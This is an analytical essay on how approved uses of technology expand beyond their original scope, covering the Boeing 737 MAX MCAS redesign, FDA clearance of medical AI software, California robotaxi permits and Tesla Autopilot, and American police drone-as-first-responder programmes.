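In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount the engines further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Regulations require the resistance pilots feel when pulling back on the control column to stay smooth, but in one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, it slackened. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

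The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the angle of attack rose too high, it pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface on the tail. The fullest account of its development is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which draws on Boeing's internal emails and interviews with its managers. In the first design, MCAS acted only when speed, angle of attack and G-force were all high, a combination airline passengers would hardly ever experience. That version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

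Each 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on either side of the nose, but MCAS read only one on each flight. These sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and jetways sometimes damage them. Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

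### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Early in 2016, about a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly when it neared a stall at low speed. Engineers often adjust control software during flight tests, and extending MCAS to low speeds was a reasonable way to meet a safety requirement. But MCAS had to move the tail much further to correct the nose at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the general manager and the chief engineer of the MAX programme approved the redesign.

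| | First design | Redesign of March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which MCAS could act | High | High and low |
| Flight conditions | Tight turns with high G-force | Also near a stall in flight without high G-force |
| Largest movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Share of the stabilizer's 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel | 14 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Uncorrected activations from neutral to full nose-down | 7 | 2 |
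| Angle-of-attack sensors read at a time | 1 | 1 |

In the first design, a false angle-of-attack reading could not set off MCAS unless the G-force was also high. The revised design kept the same number of sensors but removed the G-force condition at low speed, so one broken angle-of-attack sensor could start the software during an ordinary climb.

The redesign also made the aircraft depend on pilots reacting quickly. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second. Boeing assumed that a pilot would need one second to notice an unwanted movement and three more to respond. In those four seconds, the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees. The original limit would have stopped the movement after little more than two seconds, however slowly the pilot reacted, but the new limit allowed it to continue for nine seconds.

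Boeing had reason to doubt the four-second assumption. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". The company repeated this finding in internal documents for years but never gave it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The assumption's three-second reaction time came from FAA guidance for test flights. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, looked for research behind that guidance and found none. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), also points out that test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know which failure is coming.

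Boeing's assumption about pilots determined how many sensors MCAS needed. In airliner safety assessments, more severe failures must be rarer. A "catastrophic" failure may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in ten million, and a "major" one once in a hundred thousand. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it expected the crew to cope, so one sensor was enough. A hazardous rating would generally have required two. Boeing reviewed its hazard analysis after the redesign, but the stabilizer never reached the new limit of 2.5 degrees in the simulator tests behind the rating.

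Boeing rated the failure as hazardous outside normal flight. It met the stricter target by multiplying the failure rate by one in a thousand, its figure for the chance that an aircraft would be in those conditions. With that factor, a system that fails once in ten thousand hours appears to satisfy a limit of once in ten million hours. The Joint Authorities panel did not regard this as standard practice, and thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights.

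In December 2015 an engineer asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found the software working against his adjustments, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong. Those at a meeting a week later concluded that other systems would react to such a failure and that there was "no need to redesign".

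### What the regulator knew

In 2013, Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS because they worried that presenting it as new could bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older system that also adjusts the stabilizer. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorized to do certification work on its behalf accepted the plan. Boeing did not conceal that MCAS existed, and the description was technically accurate, but it made a new function sound like a revision of an old one.

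A large part of Boeing's motive was to let pilots of the previous 737 move to the MAX without simulator training. About three hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

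In its defence, Boeing says it told regulators about the wider range on numerous occasions and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The second claim is true, but the agency did not act on what those staff knew. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020). Boeing had not sent the agency documents detailing it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the company had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to cover low speeds. Information about MCAS was scattered across several documents and reached groups that did not talk to one another.

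By November 2016 the FAA had also delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to a unit of Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. It initially kept the two safety analyses most relevant to MCAS for its own approval, but delegated them in the last months before certification. The Boeing unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, to cover every Boeing airliner programme.

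The panel believed that FAA specialists fully informed about MCAS would probably have asked for an "issue paper", a document in which the agency works through an unusual design feature with the manufacturer. The MAX programme produced 88 issue papers, none specifically about MCAS. The panel thought such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column.

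The case does not fit neatly as either an authorized extension or a breach of the rules. The FAA formally approved the more powerful MCAS when it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, but the specialists who should have judged the danger had the weaker version in mind. Officials did not find a clear breach of the rules either. A draft FAA review after the first crash identified no "noncompliances", and the Department of Transportation's inspector general, in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the agency had followed the established process.

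The Changed Product Rule allows a manufacturer to certify a new version of an old aircraft by assessing only the parts that change and the areas those changes affect. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the fourth generation. The panel that reviewed the MAX's certification thought the rule worked for separate changes but not for their combined effect or the demands they would place on the crew. Most changes are small, and reassessing an entire aircraft for every new part would be wasteful. But with MCAS, the MAX's automated flight-control software, this approach allowed a series of judgments that each seemed sensible on their own to stand without anyone examining the aircraft as a whole.

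### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a refurbished sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening, and the crew stopped it by switching off the electrical power to the stabilizer. This took them more than three and a half minutes, whereas Boeing had assumed four seconds in its analysis. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention in the maintenance log that they had switched off the power.

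The next morning a different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than twenty times. Each time the pilots used their trim switches, the software reset and could push the nose down again five seconds later. The same bad reading also set off several other alarms, and the crew's manual did not describe MCAS. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

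Within days the FAA ordered airlines to revise their procedures for unwanted stabilizer movement, but the order did not mention MCAS. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after the aircraft left Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

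Maintenance faults and the crews' handling contributed to the crash in Indonesia. The captains of both flights had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, though some commentators blamed the pilots. If it takes an exceptional crew to survive the failure of one exposed sensor, the system does not meet the standard regulators thought they were applying.

### The 2020 certification law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared a modified MAX to fly again, with a new MCAS that compares both sensors. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* explains that the law kept the system of delegation but prohibits the FAA from delegating approval of a "novel or unusual design feature" in critical components. The FAA must also approve the manufacturer's employees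 who certify on its behalf, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*, and can penalize supervisors who interfere with them. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* adds that the agency must update its requirements on human factors in the cockpit.

The most relevant provisions deal with changes made while certification is under way. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule to carry them out, lists five kinds of information that manufacturers of large airliners must give the agency. These include how any system that can affect the flight path without a command from the crew works and can fail, and any bad handling that would break the regulations if software did not correct it. MCAS fits both descriptions. Manufacturers must also report later changes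 that would materially alter what they have disclosed, even when the FAA has delegated the approval.

The law also sets milestones at which someone must assess whether changes to a system have made it novel, which is better than waiting for the manufacturer to report them. Reviewers after March 2016 would have had to compare 0.6 degrees with 2.5, though the review would still have depended on accurate disclosure and on engineers having time to read it. The FAA expected the proposed rule to add little cost because manufacturers already submitted much of the information. This also suggests that disclosure alone will change less than the milestones and the limits on delegation. The inspector general's website still lists his recommendation to update the Changed Product Rule as open.

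### Medical software and its intended use

Medical software changes far more often than aircraft do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical software through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The clearance covers an "intended use", which federal regulations define as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the label. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements and what sales staff say.

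The FDA's rule mainly limits the device's maker. Doctors may generally use a lawfully marketed device for purposes outside its clearance, and since 2021 the regulations have stated that a maker's knowledge of such use is not enough by itself to give the device a new intended use. A hospital can therefore use a program for more purposes without asking the FDA and without the maker changing the code.

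In 2018 the FDA authorized a program from the company Viz.ai that checks brain scans for signs of a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist if it finds them. The program was meant only to move urgent patients up the queue, and a doctor still had to read every scan as usual. In April 2022 the FDA warned hospitals that some staff might not understand this limit and might be relying on such programs for diagnosis. A missing alert does not rule out a blockage, so a radiologist who looks less carefully at scans without an alert is using the program to clear patients as well as to prioritize them, probably without noticing.

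If the maker changes the device itself, the maker decides whether it needs a new clearance. Federal rules require one for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for a major change in the intended use. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software says that a maker will probably not need a new submission for a pure security fix, or for a repair that restores the device to its cleared specification, but probably will if the change creates a new risk of significant harm. A maker that decides against a new submission records its reasons in its own files, where the FDA may see them only during an inspection. A company that wrongly judged a change to be minor could thus repeat Boeing's mistake with even less contact with the regulator.

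Researchers can compare companies' advertising with the FDA's public summaries of the devices it has cleared. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs did so in a 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open*, which covered 119 devices marketed as using artificial intelligence or machine learning. They judged the marketing of 15 devices (12.6 per cent) to be discrepant with the clearance summary, that of 8 (6.7 per cent) to be contentious and that of the other 96 to be consistent. The study tested whether the summaries supported the claim that a device used AI, a narrower question than whether companies promoted uncleared medical uses. The public summaries are also short and may omit something that the FDA saw in the full file. The results are therefore better evidence that hospitals have difficulty learning what the FDA cleared than that illegal promotion is widespread.

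### Changes that the regulator approves in advance

Makers of programs that learn from data may want to retrain them several times a year, and making a new submission each time would be difficult. Congress responded in December 2022 by giving the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes planned changes in its original application, and may later make them without a new submission if it follows the plan.

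Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a maker should list in its plan the specific modifications it expects to make, explain how it will develop, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks, including how the changes might interact. Suppose the maker of a stroke program wants to support new models of scanner. Its plan could require 500 scans from each model, read independently by specialists, and a minimum detection rate. The maker could not release a retrained version under the plan if it fell short. The plan also could not cover a change from sorting the queue to diagnosing strokes, because modifications have to stay within the program's intended use.

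Such a plan is a form of the advance documentation that Ferrario wanted for the hospital triage program. The 2022 law also prevents one kind of gradual drift by requiring a competitor seeking clearance by comparison to compare its device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one the maker has since changed under its plan. The weakness of these plans is that reviewers must judge a version that does not exist yet. A plan with loose tests would amount to a broad approval, and hospitals might not notice that a program behaves differently from when they evaluated it.

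### Permits that name the roads

California regulates driverless cars by place and condition. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate the cars, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The company must declare the cars' operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves, and the DMV's approval refers to that domain.

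The first permits for commercial service, in September 2021, had terms specific enough for anyone to compare with a car's behaviour. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, could run cars without a driver on surface streets in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, could go up to 65 miles an hour in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, but with a safety driver on board. Both could operate in rain and light fog.

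The companies then asked, one step at a time, for permission to expand their services. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission held a public vote on a specific extension, which would let both charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that stalled cars were getting in the way of fire engines, but the commissioners approved it three to one.

The state could also withdraw the permits. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business at the end of 2024.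 Waymo kept expanding through permit amendments, and in November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger territory that included most of the Bay Area and stretched across southern California to San Diego.

### Driver assistance outside its stated domain

Cars that steer themselves while a person supervises need no comparable permit. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and none of those standards limits where driver assistance may operate. The carmaker lists the limits in the owner's manual, and the driver is supposed to observe them.

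Tesla said in its manual that Autosteer, the steering part of its Autopilot system, was for limited-access highways and an attentive driver. But the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash at Delray Beach. Both roads had cross traffic, which the system was not designed to handle reliably.

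After the Williston crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot issue binding rules, made two recommendations to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017. It asked them to build in safeguards that restrict automated control to the conditions it was designed for, and to find better ways to detect whether the driver is paying attention. The board also asked the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to develop a way to verify the safeguards. By early 2020 the other five companies had replied, and the board complained publicly that Tesla had not. Tesla had told investigators that such limits did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is safe to use.

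Tesla's argument for letting drivers decide where to use Autosteer has some merit, since they can see roadworks or a flooded lane that a map does not show. But drivers learn to stop watching because the system is reliable on easy roads, which is another example of automation bias. They are also less able than Tesla to judge what the software can do, and the company had both the data and the means to restrict where Autosteer worked.

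NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update that added warnings and stricter checks on the driver. The agency closed the investigation in April 2024, having found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It immediately opened a second investigation, into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued and drivers could undo part of it themselves.

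In 2026 Tesla changed its conduct under pressure from consumer law. A California judge had found in December 2025 that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled buyers, and the DMV threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars in the state. In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada, and in February the DMV said that the company had corrected its marketing and would avoid the suspension. Tesla continued to sell a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), meant for city streets as well as highways. The California case settled what Tesla could call its product but did not make anyone responsible for approving where it could drive.

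### Who judges the change, and the price of waiting

| Regime | Who decides that a change needs approval | Time involved |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners before the 2020 law | Largely the manufacturer, including employees acting for the FAA | Almost five years from application to certification for the MAX |
| Airliners under the 2020 law | The manufacturer discloses; the FAA must assess novelty at milestones | Reviews fall within the certification schedule |
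| Medical software without a change plan | The maker, on the basis of FDA guidance | An FDA target of 90 review days, plus the maker's time to prepare and answer questions |
| Medical software with a change plan | The FDA, in advance | No new review for changes that follow the plan |
| Driverless cars in California | The permit terms, which the state must amend | About six weeks for the passenger permit when Waymo expanded to Los Angeles in early 2024 |
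| Driver assistance | The maker, with federal action only after a defect appears | No wait before release; six years from the NTSB's recommendations to the Autopilot recall |

California's permits leave the least room for argument, because a street or a speed limit is easy to check. They would be much less useful for a change like the MCAS redesign, which altered how the aircraft behaved rather than where it flew. New software could make a Waymo car drive more aggressively at junctions while it kept to the same streets and speeds, and a trigger based on place and speed would miss that change.

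Delaying a change can do harm. A hospital that waits months for a better stroke program may miss strokes in the meantime, and Waymo argues that its cars crash less than human drivers do. Delay also gives companies a reason to describe a large change as a small one, as the minutes of Boeing's 2013 meeting show. Boeing was trying to spare airlines some simulator sessions and itself some extra scrutiny. The MAX was later grounded in the United States for twenty months. An agreed change plan weakens that incentive, since a company gains nothing by disguising a change it already has permission to make. But such a plan suits only changes that the maker can describe and test in advance, and in early 2016 Boeing's engineers were responding to a handling problem they had just discovered in flight.

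## Police drones: from named emergencies to routine calls

Approvals for police drones more often list the situations in which officers may fly them, such as a hostage-taking or a search for a missing person, whereas California's permits for driverless cars limit where a car may go. A force can add a situation to its list without buying a new aircraft or changing any software. Since 2018 a growing number of American forces have added ordinary calls to the 911 emergency number, under a model called "drone as first responder".

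### From call to recording

*Drone as First Responder*, a guide from CJTTEC, a technology-testing centre linked to the US Justice Department, describes the usual sequence. Staff watch incoming calls and pick those where a drone would help and the weather and airspace allow a flight. In Brookhaven, Georgia, an operator listens to the call live and asks a pilot on a rooftop to launch. Other forces keep their drones in charging boxes on roofs and fly them from a control room. In Campbell, California, the box opens and the drone flies a pre-programmed route to the call, the programme's manager explains in the FAA's *Drone Debrief*. The drone sends live video to the pilot, supervisors and officers on their way. It then flies back to recharge, and staff file a record of the flight. In Los Angeles, pilots switch on the camera when the drone reaches the scene, and the video uploads automatically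 to the police evidence database after the drone docks, according to The LA Local.

Software now does much of the flying, but in most programmes a person still decides whether to launch. In some systems, though, a gunshot detector can trigger a launch, and police in Miami Beach are testing one that sends a drone to the location of an officer's body camera when the officer requests backup. The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026) reports that the head of Skydio, which makes the drones Los Angeles uses, has demonstrated how two officers could run eight drones at once, with software that follows people automatically. As each flight takes up less of an officer's time, a force has less reason to save its drones for the worst emergencies.

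### Arlington: from fireworks to burglaries

Police in Arlington, Texas, first used drones as first responders for complaints about fireworks on holidays such as the Fourth of July. They now also send drones to burglaries, assaults and missing-person cases, according to Police1's *Texas PD expands DFR program after receiving approval to deploy drones remotely*. The department prohibits general surveillance and random monitoring, logs every flight, and starts recording only when it has "a valid law enforcement reason".

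The new uses are more serious than the old one, so a resident who accepted a drone over a fireworks party has little reason to object to one over a burglary. But the type of call now barely limits the programme, since police have a valid law enforcement reason for almost any call they answer. The department announced the expansion in a news release, and the only outside approval Police1 mentions is a federal aviation waiver.

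### Los Angeles: five steps in nine years

Los Angeles has a better paper trail because a civilian Police Commission votes on the department's drone policy.

| Date | What the change allowed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | One-year pilot for the SWAT team, which handles armed stand-offs | Police Commission, by 3 votes to 1 |
| 2019 | Permanent use; bomb and hazardous-materials units added | Police Commission |
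| December 2020 | Ten listed circumstances, including serious collisions involving city property | Police Commission |
| June 2025 | Calls for service, high-risk incidents, investigations, large events and natural disasters | Police Commission |
| August 2026 | Permanent first-responder unit | Police department, by an operations order |

The Associated Press (2017) reported that the pilot program covered only "dangerous, high-risk tactical situations" and catastrophes. When LAPD won permanent approval, the permitted uses were still mostly events such as hostage situations and active shooters, according to Government Fleet. LAPD's *Small Unmanned Aerial System Program Deployment Guidelines and Procedures* (2020) set the most detailed limits, allowing flights "solely" in the ten circumstances. A bureau commander had to approve each flight, and the department then had to notify the chief and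 two commissioners. Pilots normally had to record the whole flight, and a copy of the log went to the inspector general. The guidelines also banned weapons and facial recognition software.

*L.A. Police Commission approves PD's drone program for DFR uses*, by the Los Angeles Times reporter Jany, describes several reasons the commission loosened these rules in June 2025. A series of burglaries on the city's west side had caused a public outcry. A police commander complained that the old policy caused delays because normally only a deputy chief or someone more senior at the scene could send a drone to a bomb threat. Commissioner Rasha Gerges Shields said the early rules had made sense for an unproven technology but had left the department "behind the times". The commission kept the bans on weapons and facial recognition.

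The LA Local (2026) reported that the department flew drones 3,030 times to support calls for service and 480 times in high-risk operations from June to December 2025. The SWAT team, the only unit allowed to fly drones in 2017, used them 33 times. The department passed the 2025 total within the first four months of 2026.

The first-responder programme began on 16 July 2025 as a 90-day trial and was extended by 90 days, to 4 January 2026. According to LAPD's *Drone as First Responder*, the pilot ended on 13 August 2026, when the department set up a permanent unit. By then the programme had most of its money. The Los Angeles Police Commission's *Donation Valued at $2,100,000.00 from the Los Angeles Police Foundation* (2026) shows that a private charity offered $2.1 million in equipment and installation, and that a grant to combat retail theft provided another $1.8 million. The proposed docking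 sites included shopping centres, and the department's stated goal was to cover the whole city.

Neither the city's administrative officer nor its legislative analyst had completed a financial analysis when a council committee endorsed the gift, according to the Los Angeles City Council's *Public Safety Committee Report* (2026). The police department plans to ask for city funding when the three-year contract ends. The council will then have to decide whether to pay for a service that officers already rely on, which is harder to refuse than a new one.

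### Drones over protests

The Intercept counted drone launches over two protests, using public flight data that the researcher John Wiseman had collected. It found 31 launches on 31 January 2026, over a protest against immigration raids, and 32 on 28 March, over a "No Kings" march against the Trump administration. Drones began circling the "No Kings" march at 2 p.m., and nine flights had begun before police ordered the crowd to disperse at 5.30 p.m.

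The department's two explanations are not fully consistent. A lieutenant told The Intercept that "99 percent of the time" drones go to a protest because a commander has reported a crime in progress, though sometimes the department just wants to see how big a crowd is. The drone programme's manager told the commission that flights over peaceful protests were for "crowd awareness, crowd behavior assessments and crowd size assessments". He said one of the March flights responded to a report of someone possibly throwing objects. He also compared the drones to the helicopters and lookouts that police have long used to watch crowds.

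The protest flights extended the drones' use but were probably within the approved scope. The 2025 policy covers large events, and officials told commissioners that it allowed police to monitor mass protests for safety. Commissioner Teresa Sánchez-Gordon had asked about demonstrations before the vote. The department's public web page, however, describes a service that responds to emergency calls and to requests from officers at the scene.

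The policy's remaining limit forbids officers to record or photograph a protest in order to identify people who are not breaking the law, but they can still watch live. The department says it records at protests only when a crime is occurring, whereas the 2020 order required pilots to record nearly everything. Recording less protects marchers, especially because the department keeps footage indefinitely, but it also leaves auditors with less evidence of where pilots pointed the camera. The public flight portal, which the department promised in 2025, let outsiders count launches but does not show the video.

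### Fines from the air

Los Angeles may soon use its drones against illegal fireworks, the purpose for which Arlington first used its own. In September 2025 the city council asked whether police could use drones to identify and fine people who set off illegal fireworks. The department's reply, in *Illegal Fireworks* (Los Angeles Police Commission, 2026), describes how nearby Riverside fines property owners based on drone video. Riverside issued 65 citations totaling $97,500 in the 2025 holiday season.

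Los Angeles law requires proof that somebody acted wilfully, and video from above can rarely supply it. One option in the department's paper is to make property owners liable even if they did not know about the fireworks, though the department admits that this may be unfair when the owner has rented the house out. This change would be a good example of reverse adaptation, because the city would be changing the offence to suit what a drone can film. Jany reported in *LAPD* (2026) that by April 2026 the department was planning holiday fireworks missions and flights to street takeovers, in which drivers block a junction to perform stunts.

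### New York: the practice and the published policy

The New York Police Department (NYPD) set its own limits on drone use. In December 2018 it presented 14 drones for uses such as search and rescue, hostage situations and hazardous materials incidents, the Associated Press (2018) reported. It also published a list of uses it ruled out, which Engadget's *NYPD police officers will start using drones* (2018) reproduced: routine patrol, traffic enforcement, immobilizing vehicles or suspects, "warrantless surveillance" and use as a weapon.

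The NYPD's formal policy, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), was looser than the 2018 list. It required no court authorization for aerial surveillance of areas "exposed to public observation", a qualification the 2018 list did not contain. The last permitted use was "public safety, emergency, and other situations" approved by the Chief of Department, the highest-ranking uniformed officer, so the policy could cover almost anything the chief thought lawful.

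At the end of August 2023 the department said it would use drones to check on backyard parties over the Labor Day weekend. The 2021 policy arguably allowed this if the chief approved, but few people would have expected it from the 2018 announcement. A city law requires the department to publish an addendum when it wants to use surveillance technology for a purpose it has not disclosed. NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) lists an addendum dated 8 September 2023, four days after the holiday, that updated the approved uses. The version of the policy in force later that month also let the chief's designee approve unlisted situations. The dates suggest but do not prove that the department changed the policy to cover flights it had already made.

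In *An Assessment of NYPD's Compliance with the POST Act* (2024), the NYPD's inspector general, who works within the New York City Department of Investigation, compared the force's drone policy with its practice. The policy said that one specialist unit operated and supervised every drone, but the transit, highway, emergency and counterterrorism units, among others, had run their own programmes without that unit. The policy did not disclose that some drones could fly fully autonomously, map places in three dimensions or carry attachments for breaking windows. The inspector general could not determine whether flights had followed the rules, because the NYPD supplied deployment records for only one bureau.

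By then New York had 100 drones and had started its own first-responder programme, which sent them to robberies, gunshot alerts and searches for missing people. The department reported more than 4,000 flights in a year. By February 2026 its policy began with the response to "select priority emergency incidents", a use the 2021 version had not mentioned.

New York is a clearer case of function creep than Los Angeles, where the commission voted for broader uses before the first-responder flights began. In New York, units used drones that the published rules reserved for another unit, and six years after the first announcement the inspector general still could not reconstruct what those units had done with them.

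### A waiver meant to prevent collisions

First-responder programmes also need permission from the FAA, the federal aviation regulator. A drone pilot must normally keep the aircraft in sight to avoid collisions, so a police force needs a waiver to fly one from a desk across town. The FAA does not judge whether a flight would intrude on anyone's privacy, but waivers often took months to get, which slowed the spread of the programmes.

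In April 2025 the FAA introduced a faster process, and most applicants now get an answer within a week. The agency reasoned that technology could replace some of the human observers who used to watch the sky.

| Period | Waivers | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to April 2025 | 976 | About 12 |
| First two months of the new process | 410 | About 205 |
| First eight months of the new process | More than 950 | About 120 |

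The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained the first figure from the FAA. The second appears in an earlier EFF article (2025), and the third is the FAA's own. EFF found that more than 1,000 police, fire and other emergency agencies had waivers under the new process by February 2026.

Far fewer agencies have working first-responder programmes than have waivers. CJTTEC, writing after the change, estimated that 1,700 agencies used drones in some way but that only "several dozen" had a first-responder programme, and it cautioned that nobody knew the exact number. A force with a waiver still has to find money, pilots and rooftops. The number of waivers is also an imperfect count of agencies, because one department could hold several under the old system.

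The FAA had sound aviation reasons for speeding up its process. But in cities that had never written a privacy rule for drones, the delay had provided some of the protection such a rule would have. The faster process removed that protection, and no official responsible for privacy took part in the decision.

### Florida's exceptions

Florida passed a law in 2013 limiting police use of drones. According to WKMG's *Police drone programs expand in Central Florida, but restrictions remain* (2026), police need a warrant to gather evidence or information with a drone, unless they suspect immediate danger or the destruction of evidence, or need to prevent damage to property. In 2021 the legislature added an exception for monitoring crowds of 50 or more, provided the head of the police agency authorizes the use in writing.

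Most first-responder flights fit one of these exceptions. If a caller reports a man breaking into a shop, officers can say that they need to prevent damage or stop him destroying evidence. If 200 people march past the shop, the crowd exception applies even if none of them has done anything wrong. The warrant requirement still matters for planned surveillance, such as watching one suspect's house for a week, but police will seldom need a warrant to fly a drone from call to call.

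The exceptions have good uses. Police in Lady Lake found a man with dementia within minutes after he had wandered off at night, and few people would want an officer to wait for a warrant in such a case. In Orlando, a drone tracked a burglary suspect across a rooftop. The crowd exception is different because it does not require any danger. The legislature adopted it openly, so it is an authorized extension, but it removed the warrant requirement from the flights most likely to record people's political activity.

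### Response times and crime

Police argue for wider use mainly because drones are fast. Many departments are short of officers, and in New Orleans the average response time rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 in 2023. Brookhaven's drones went to more than 1,700 calls in 2024, reached 72 per cent of them before any officer, and arrived in 70 seconds on average. In Chula Vista, California, which started the first programme in 2018, drones clear a quarter of calls before ground units arrive, according to the University of Virginia. Los Angeles officials estimate that a drone arrives first about half the time and lets police cancel other units in about 10 per cent of cases.

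Faster information can also make an encounter safer. In Queens, New York, in August 2024, drones with infrared cameras showed officers the locations of three armed intruders while residents were still captive in the house. In Los Angeles, a drone found a man on a roof with what looked like a handgun but turned out to be a replica, and officers surrounded the building and arrested him.

The departments compiled these figures themselves, without a comparison group. Staff choose calls close to a dock and in good weather, where a drone is likely to arrive first. A drone cannot make an arrest or give most kinds of first aid, so its arrival is not equivalent to an officer's. When a drone clears a call, the problem may have been minor or already over. EFF cites an analysis that found many of Chula Vista's flights were for low-risk calls about homeless people, mental health or loud music. A department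 could learn more by sending drones to a random half of eligible calls and comparing the two halves on injuries, use of force and the time until an officer arrived.

The evidence that drones help solve crimes is weaker still. *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026), a presentation for Berkeley's police oversight board, compared how often San Francisco police solved different crimes before and after they began using drones. For robbery, assault and burglary, where police used drones often, the average clearance rate rose 3.3 percentage points in the year before and 3.9 in the year after. For the control group of rape, arson and larceny, where police used drones little or not at all, it rose 1.2 and 7.1 points. Maftah concluded that the crimes with many drone flights had done worse than the control group.

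The comparison cannot support much of a conclusion. Maftah describes it as "descriptive, not causal" and notes that arson, whose clearance rate jumped from 9.2 to 27.1 per cent, drove the control group's improvement. Without arson, the control group's gain falls from about 2.6 points to 1.7, and the crimes with many drone flights show a slightly larger gain. With so few categories, one unusual year can reverse the result. The presentation's more useful finding is that 78 per cent of San Francisco's drone missions concerned property crime, since the usual argument for these programmes is about danger to life.

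### Baltimore's surveillance planes

The leading American appeals ruling on aerial police surveillance concerned planes. In 2020 Baltimore's police hired a company to fly planes over the city in daylight with cameras that photographed about 90 per cent of it every second. A person appeared only as a dot, but analysts could follow the dot from a shooting to a house and use cameras on the ground to identify the person. Police used the images only for serious crimes such as murder and armed robbery, and the company normally deleted them after 45 days.

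In June 2021, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit ruled 8 to 7 in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* that police had violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, by using images of the whole city without a warrant. The court relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week of a person's phone-location records. The majority reasoned that several weeks of these images would reveal people's habits, even with gaps at night.

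The programme had already ended when the court ruled, although the court is often credited with stopping it. The planes last flew in October 2020, when the six-month pilot ended, and the city cancelled the contract in February 2021. The court could still decide the case because the police held some of the images. The ruling restricted how they could use those images and made it very difficult to start a similar programme again.

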